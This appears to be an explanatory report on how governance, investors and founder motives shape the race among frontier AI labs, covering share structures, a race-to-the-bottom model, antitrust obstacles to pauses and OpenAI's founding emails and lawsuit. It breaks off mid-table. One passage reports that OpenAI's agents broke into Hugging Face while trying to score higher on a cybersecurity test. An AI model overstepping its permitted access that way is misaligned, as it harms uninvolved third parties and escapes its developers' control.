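# Founder ambition and investor pressure in the race between frontier AI companies

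## Who decides at an AI company, and what counts as competitive escalation?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026, the American ones include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI company xAI earlier in the year. Microsoft builds models too and owns a large part of OpenAI. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, and some of their leaders have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.

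The race costs more than any founder can pay alone. *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (Axios, 2026) described even the strongest competitors as under pressure to turn to the stock market. SpaceX held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). The founders now share ownership of these companies with funds, suppliers, employees and the public. Which of them can decide to spend more, release sooner or test for longer depends on company law and each company's charter, and often has little to do with who owns the most.

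### Owning a company and controlling it

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits, which is ownership in the economic sense, and a vote at shareholder meetings. Control is the power to decide, and it comes from votes, board seats, and vetoes over particular decisions. A company can distribute ownership and control in different proportions, and most of the large AI companies do.

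Founders who keep control with a minority of the shares usually do so through supervoting stock, which carries more votes per share than the ordinary stock sold to the public. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 90, with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. That is enough to decide any vote that needs a simple majority, though the founder receives only 10% of any profit the company pays out. More generally, a holder with a fraction *f* of the shares and *k* votes per share, when all other shares have one vote, has a majority if *k* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*. For a 10% holder, *k* must be above nine.

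Issuing shares to raise money dilutes this kind of control. If the same company issues 50 new one-vote shares, the founder's 100 votes become 100 out of 240, or 41.7%, and the founder loses the majority. Anthropic chose a design that avoids this. Its seven co-founders hold a single share through an entity called the Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters however many other shares exist, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before an IPO. The special share pays nothing. The founders' wealth is in ordinary shares, and together they hold about 1.7 billion, including some stock options, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price, that comes to roughly an eighth of the company.

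A company's charter can reserve board seats for particular holders, so a shareholder with most of the votes on general matters may still not control the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The Founder LLC can outvote everyone else on the remaining three, so public shareholders cannot fill any seat on their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also traces the idea to the New York Times, where one family's class of shares elects most of the board.

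In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) explains that an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred investors. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so three directors, including the one elected by investors, could have blocked a decision that the other four supported.

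Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" when one person or group holds most of the votes for directors, and they exempt it from some requirements for independent directors. According to the Reuters reporting in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, and it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

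### What a board can do, and for whom

A company's board has the final say over the executives who run it from day to day. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves new shares, large loans and the biggest contracts. It can also order management to hold back a product, such as an AI model that has done badly in safety tests.

Those who elect the directors do not have these powers themselves. A majority shareholder cannot order an engineer to cancel a release, and Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to act. Each extra step takes time and gives the other side a chance to organise. Even directors with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the decision last if staff and investors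 object. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Boards also rely on what executives tell them. Directors who meet a few times a year and see a summary of the test results are poorly placed to overrule the people who ran the tests.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and those it serves. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever gave them the seat, so a director whom a founder elected still owes the duty to the company and all its shareholders. Judges in Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, seldom second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, so boards have considerable discretion. An ordinary company's directors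 may delay a product for safety's sake if they can explain how the delay serves shareholders in the long run, for example by avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers' trust.

### The public benefit corporation

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not need that explanation. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's operating company is also a PBC.

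The duty to "balance" is weak. Delaware's statute does not put the public purpose above returns, and it protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that gave safety modest weight and growth a great deal would probably meet that standard. The corporate form thus permits directors to sacrifice profit but rarely requires them to. OpenAI accepted stricter terms on safety decisions from two state attorneys general. Anthropic used the permission to warn investors in its filing that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even over the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

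In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company. Once the company is listed, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Customers, neighbours and other members of the public can sue only over other wrongs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, while Delaware's cannot.

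Shareholders gain when the share price rises, so they are unlikely to defend a purpose that may lower it. Listing does lower the stake they need to sue the directors, from 2% of the company to $2 million in shares. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% is about $22 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a campaign group could afford. But an investor who thinks the directors have neglected returns could sue on the same terms.

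### Four kinds of investor

Venture funds pool money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and invest it in young companies. They have to return the money, commonly after about ten years, so they need the companies to be sold or listed by then. They usually buy preferred shares and negotiate the rights attached to them deal by deal, often including a board seat. Anthropic's preferred investors had one board seat before the IPO.

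A strategic investor also sells to the company, buys from it or competes with it. Alphabet does all three with Anthropic. It took part in a $26 billion private placement alongside the IPO, as did Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC. The Tech Portal puts the stakes of Google and Amazon at more than $100 billion each. These partners mostly hold non-voting Anthropic shares, but they can still influence the company as suppliers, since a frontier lab cannot train its next model without chips and data-centre capacity. Axios called the industry's funding "deeply circular", with fierce rivals dependent on one another's survival.

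When a founder controls the votes, public shareholders influence the company mainly through its share price, which they can push down by selling on any trading day. A falling price makes the next fundraising more expensive and reduces the pay of everyone paid partly in stock.

Employees paid partly in shares can become rich if the company grows and they are allowed to sell. Anthropic barred most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days after the IPO, and its co-founders for up to a year, but let other employees sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Employees can also leave, which gives them influence at a company short of researchers. At Anthropic, a class of shares also gives them a vote on a few matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees acting together could overrule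 the trust.

Some large investors don't fit these types well. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, are not venture funds with a ten-year term. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that both were in talks to join a funding round of about $30 billion at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

### Three signs of competitive escalation

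Competitive escalation means spending more, releasing sooner or loosening safeguards because a rival has done so or is expected to. Outsiders can observe all three, but it is harder to establish that a rival was the reason.

Spending is clearest in compute commitments, which are contracts to buy large amounts of computing capacity in future years. By its November filing, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, that total equals about thirteen years of sales, and the $69.8 billion due within twelve months slightly exceeds one year's. A company would sign such contracts only if it expected enormous growth. Rivalry may be part of the reason, but so may demand that the company already cannot meet.

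Release speed can be measured by the time between one model and the next, and by the time between the end of training and the launch. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, while Dario Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. This sequence is weak evidence of escalation, because a frontier model takes months to prepare and Anthropic must have started work on Opus 5.5 well before Astra appeared. OpenAI's launch could at most have led Anthropic to move the release date or shorten the final tests, and only internal records would show whether it did.

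A company weakens its safeguards when it drops a written commitment, cuts its testing time, or raises the level of danger at which it promises to stop. It can also make a promise conditional on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Such a condition counts as escalation if it replaces a firmer promise and the company made the change with competitors in mind.

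The best public evidence that competition drove a company's decision is the company naming its rivals as the reason. Mowshowitz finds an example in the same filing, where Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. But a prospectus is imperfect evidence of motive, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company from later lawsuits. Actions that put the company at a disadvantage are harder to dismiss. A lab that delays a model while its rivals carry on is resisting escalation, whatever its filings contain.

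The definition of competitive escalation excludes fundraising, although fundraising pays for everything the definition covers. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out a 2026 IPO and that its priority, by its own account, was safety. Weeks later, according to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI was hurrying to close its private funding round before Anthropic listed. It remains the only one of the six companies below whose shares the public cannot buy.

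| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Listed in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC, with a nonprofit (the OpenAI Foundation) as part-owner | The OpenAI Foundation | No; its president expects it to be ready in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; the Founder LLC has the deciding vote on the rest | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| SpaceX/xAI | Ordinary for-profit company | Shareholders, with power concentrated in Elon Musk | Yes, since June 2026 |
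| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg's supervoting stock gives him a majority | Yes |
| Alphabet | Ordinary for-profit company | Shareholders; co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes through supervoting stock | Yes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit company | Shareholders, at one vote per share, with no controlling holder | Yes |

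## Why would a company race if its leaders think racing is dangerous?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no lab had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company can end up racing despite such concerns even without greed or self-deception, though either might explain why these two companies race.

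### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

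A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the value the team loses because the rival won instead. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the front-runner is ahead of its nearest follower by *D* (the paper writes Δ). The follower can still win by being more reckless. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the follower has to go just below *s* − *D*, and winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to it. Letting the front-runner win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

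*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The front-runner wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the front-runner chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, by letting the front-runner win, so it has no reason to try. If enmity halves to 0.25, the front-runner's safety doubles to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect. The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the front-runner still limits its safety to avoid being overtaken.

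Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. The table applies their formulas to μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
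| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in all three rows. But it can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. At μ = 4, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

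Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a particular reason to cut corners. Frontier labs know a good deal about one another, since they publish test scores and sell access to their models. By this result, more secrecy might help, but it also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote to the 2013 paper. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy deprives the public of a proper debate about the danger.

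### Where enmity comes from

Enmity in this sense doesn't require anyone to dislike anyone. The model's values of 1 and 0 are a rescaling of whatever the people in charge care about. If they value their own safe success at *W*, a rival's at *L* and a disaster at *X*, then

*e* = (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *X*).

The follower's *e* limits the front-runner's safety, because the front-runner is guarding against what the follower might do. If the follower's leaders value their own success (*W*) at 100, the front-runner's at 50 and a disaster at 0, enmity is 0.5, as in the example above. If its founder also values being first, for its own sake, at another 100, *W* rises to 200, enmity rises to 0.75, and a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 lowers its safety from 0.4 to about 0.27. A prize that goes mostly to the winner also raises enmity and lowers safety. If *W* stays at 100 and the loser can expect only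 10, enmity is 0.9 and safety falls to 0.22.

Fear of disaster reduces enmity but doesn't remove it, so people who fear a disaster can still bring one about in a close race. If the follower's executives rate a disaster at −100 instead of 0, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.8. With the same enmity but a lead of only 0.05, the front-runner's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

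Sharing the prize should make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by the winner to give away part of an enormous profit. In the example with values of 100 and 50, a winner that gives 10 to the loser keeps 90, and the loser's value rises to 60. Enmity drops to 1/3, and the front-runner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An investor who owns shares in both companies is in a similar position, since they profit whichever company wins.

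### "Better that we lead than someone less careful"

Executives who fear AI and build it anyway often argue that the technology is coming regardless and that a careful company should be in front. The race model supports this argument when, for example, three companies have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75, and enmity is 0.5. The front-runner leads by 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it quit, the company at 0.8 would lead by only 0.05 and choose a safety level of 0.1, so the front-runner is right to stay.

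But if the weakest company is at 0.4 instead of 0.75, the company that takes over has a lead of 0.4 and can choose a safety level of 0.8, so the race becomes safer if the front-runner leaves. In both cases, the effect of leaving depends on how closely matched the remaining companies are, not on the front-runner's good intentions.

For a company thinking of joining the race, the argument is weaker still. In the model, a newcomer with a capability of 0.9 never wins, but it halves the front-runner's lead and cuts the front-runner's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. A careful company might make up for this in ways the model omits. It could invent safety methods that its rivals copy, or persuade legislators to require them. It might also get more safety from each month of delay than its rivals would. Those benefits have to outweigh the pressure it adds, and the company making the argument is poorly placed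 to judge whether they do.

When every company believes the argument, none of them holds back because of it. If two companies do not care who wins (*e* = 0), but each thinks the other is only half as likely to succeed safely as it claims, the follower values the front-runner's victory at *s*/2 instead of *s*. The follower then holds back only if *s* − *D* ≤ *s*/2, or *s* ≤ 2*D*. With a lead of 0.2, the front-runner's safety level is 0.4, the same as with enmity of 0.5, so distrust alone can cause the same race as a contest for money or glory.

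In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Only one of them can be the most careful. Governments reason the same way about countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

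### How well does the model fit the industry?

The model assumes a single finishing line, which the AI industry may not have. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the doubt that any company or country could ever say it had won, or know beforehand that a particular advance would give it a decisive advantage. The survey rejects this view, arguing that it underestimates what human-level AI would be worth to a single owner. The commercial evidence so far favours the sceptics, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have leading models and large revenues. If coming second still pays well, *L* is close to *W* and enmity is low. That could change if AI systems start to design their own successors, because a small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up. Anthropic's warning to investors about using AI to improve AI suggests that it at least considers this possible.

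A race with many stages gives companies other reasons to be careful. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete several steps. Safe developers spend resources on safety at each step, while unsafe developers skip this and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, so a high enough risk deters developers from skipping safety even without a regulator. Armstrong and colleagues instead assumed that a disaster ruins everyone.

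Real accidents have fallen somewhere between the two. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI lost time, but the breach also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in the risk. Customers can also punish carelessness when there are many rounds. Mark Zuckerberg argued that labs have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. That incentive works for faults that customers notice in time, but it does little to prevent a catastrophic first accident.

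The model's least realistic assumption is probably that companies can choose a known level of risk, and it makes the model too optimistic. A lab cannot simply choose *s* = 0.8, because it has to discover how to make a system safe, and that takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while it knows how to handle more capability than it has built. Racing increases the capability it has built and gives researchers less time to use each generation of models to study safety. If development goes twice as fast, a stronger generation replaces each one in half the time. A company could therefore spend the same share of its budget on safety and still become less safe.

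The companies also disagree about the size of the risk. The one with the lowest estimate sees the least reason to slow down, and it puts pressure on the others to keep up even if its estimate is wrong.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Every team in the model would gain from a pact on safety. The five teams that don't know any team's capability face a 60% risk of disaster, and a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives each an expected payoff of 0.24. If all five chose total safety, each would expect 0.60. But if one team secretly cut its safety to 0.9 while the others kept to the pact, it would expect 0.62. That small gain is enough to make the pact fail if nobody can check compliance.

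Appeals to conscience have done little to change this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead points out that no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful about countries, arguing that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Companies face a further difficulty because a binding promise between them may be illegal.

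Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are among these, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

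The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause by its developer and by others building similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would stop the companies from cheating would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

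Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Clubic reported that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body, comparable to a medical or bar association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. It claims only that a court might then judge the ban under the rule of reason, not that the ban would survive.

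Without an antitrust exemption, any company may still slow down alone, and companies can probably exchange technical warnings. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that a useful precedent for sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but considers talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development much riskier.

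Antitrust law also prohibits companies from agreeing to be less careful. The European Commission fined carmakers that had agreed not to clean exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum, and an agreement among AI labs to hold back safety features could lead to similar charges.

Fear of antitrust law may discourage companies from cooperating even in legal ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust worries may prevent closer cooperation. Commercial secrecy would explain the restriction to public models equally well.

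On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the executives' replies to Amodei as evidence of a pact to slow down, but don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Friendly public statements are weak evidence of a binding agreement. Still, a company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage, and no federal agency can protect it from suits by private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

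Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the combination of new regulation and an exemption "moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from challengers. His suspicion has some support in theory, because a pact that freezes everyone's position most benefits whichever company is ahead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

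The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern and said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

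Antitrust specialists mostly oppose such an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of competition experts, the most common view was that existing law is adequate but that official guidance would help. A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. As described, the bill would make it easier to share warnings but would not reduce the antitrust risk of an agreement on the pace of development.

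A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of danger would remove most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead notes, a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring. If regulators could enforce the law, no American lab would gain by continuing after the others stopped. But the law would not bind a lab in China, so it would not answer Bessent's objection.

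## Does founder ambition make AI companies escalate?

A founder can want at least four things from an AI company: to be first, to keep control, to get rich, and to keep the technology from someone they trust less. These motives often lead to the same decision, but not always. A founder who mainly wants to win will not join a stronger rival, however careful it is. If an investment would make the company more valuable but give investors votes, a founder who wants wealth will accept it and one who wants control will refuse. A founder who mainly worries about an untrustworthy rival should be content to let a trustworthy one win.

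Founders' public statements rarely separate these motives, because the last one sounds much better than the others. OpenAI is unusual because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, made years of private emails public.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court documents and emails that OpenAI itself released. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, the AI lab that Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Two months later he wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to prevent any single company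 or person from controlling AI.

Altman's first plan fits that motive. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it for the good of the world. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built.

The wish to win appears almost as early. In November 2015 Musk objected to announcing $100 million of funding because it would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. By OpenAI's later account, Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, while its other donors together gave over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, and he proposed raising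 everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

Anyone who feared Google would also have to compete with it, so these emails cannot show which motive came first. An exchange about OpenAI's promise to spread AI as widely as possible is more revealing. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that this could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the company could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. The public took this openness as a safeguard against concentrated power, but at least one founder also saw it as a way to hire.

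Rising costs then put pressure on all of them, whatever they wanted. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computer cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked for OpenAI to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. He estimated that the equipment would cost $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work, might need nearly $10 billion of hardware. Donations could not easily pay for that, and the founders began to plan a for-profit company. But Sutskever was not only trying to keep up, since he also hoped to secure exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras, which would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors.

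### The quarrel over control

The founders could not agree on who would run the for-profit company. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, recorded that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had one non-negotiable condition: no one person could have absolute control of AGI, and any early control by Musk had to end after two or three years.

Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares, according to a message from Brockman. In September he proposed a board with four seats for his side and three for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. Four seats out of 16 would give him 25% of the votes, the least he would be comfortable with.

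Under the plan, new directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a newcomer. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his directors could have kept the board at seven and preserved his majority indefinitely, so his promise to give up control depended on his goodwill.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he hated being a chief executive, but he insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. All of them had feared that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman thought it was a bad idea to make it possible for Musk to create one. They also asked Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected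 to his political goals.

They also admitted in writing that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. In his private diary, which became evidence at the trial, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. He may have meant this literally. A donor who suspects that other people will use his gifts to gain shares for themselves has reason to stop giving, whether or not he wants control. But his reply did not address their concern about dictatorship.

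Sutskever and Brockman should have accepted if they were guided by money and the wish to win. They told Musk that joining forces gave the project its best chance of success, and they risked losing their largest donor by refusing. Their refusal is the best evidence in the emails that fear of concentrated power affected a decision, but it isn't conclusive because refusing also protected their own influence.

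In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. He then endorsed a suggestion by Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla, to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund it from car sales. The others declined, and Musk left the board in February. OpenAI (2024) claims in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that he told staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. Musk's fear of Google was probably sincere, but each remedy he supported in these months would have put him in charge.

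Both sides in a lawsuit chose most of these documents, and long passages are blacked out. The emails still have an advantage over later interviews because their writers did not know that AI would become so valuable or that a court would read them.

### What the court decided, and what it left open

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed another in federal court in August. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use gifts for the donor's purpose, and had enriched themselves unjustly by adding a for-profit arm. He had given OpenAI $38 million (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). He wanted OpenAI to pay its nonprofit arm more than $130 billion, and he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit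 in return for his gifts, and that he sued only after founding a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring the main claim, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains. The jury found that he had known about the conduct he sued over by 2021. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

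Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not need to consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. The verdict therefore isn't evidence of anyone's motives.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal, and that the judge suggested an appeal might be hard to win. A losing party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, and Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still undecided. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once. By mid-August the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's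 Chinese-language review of the case, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. By then the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything, including OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk's company xAI has filed an appeal against OpenAI in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

Each side accused the other of ambition. Musk told the court he had been a fool to pay for someone else's start-up, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Gold and Delouya report that the exhibits included texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion, but if the nonprofit had accepted, he would have gained control of his main competitor.

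### Companies founded by people who left

OpenAI was founded in response to Google. People who left OpenAI founded at least four more AI companies, and each founder could cite distrust of their former colleagues as the reason.

| Company | Founder who left OpenAI | What it set out to do | Did it become a frontier competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
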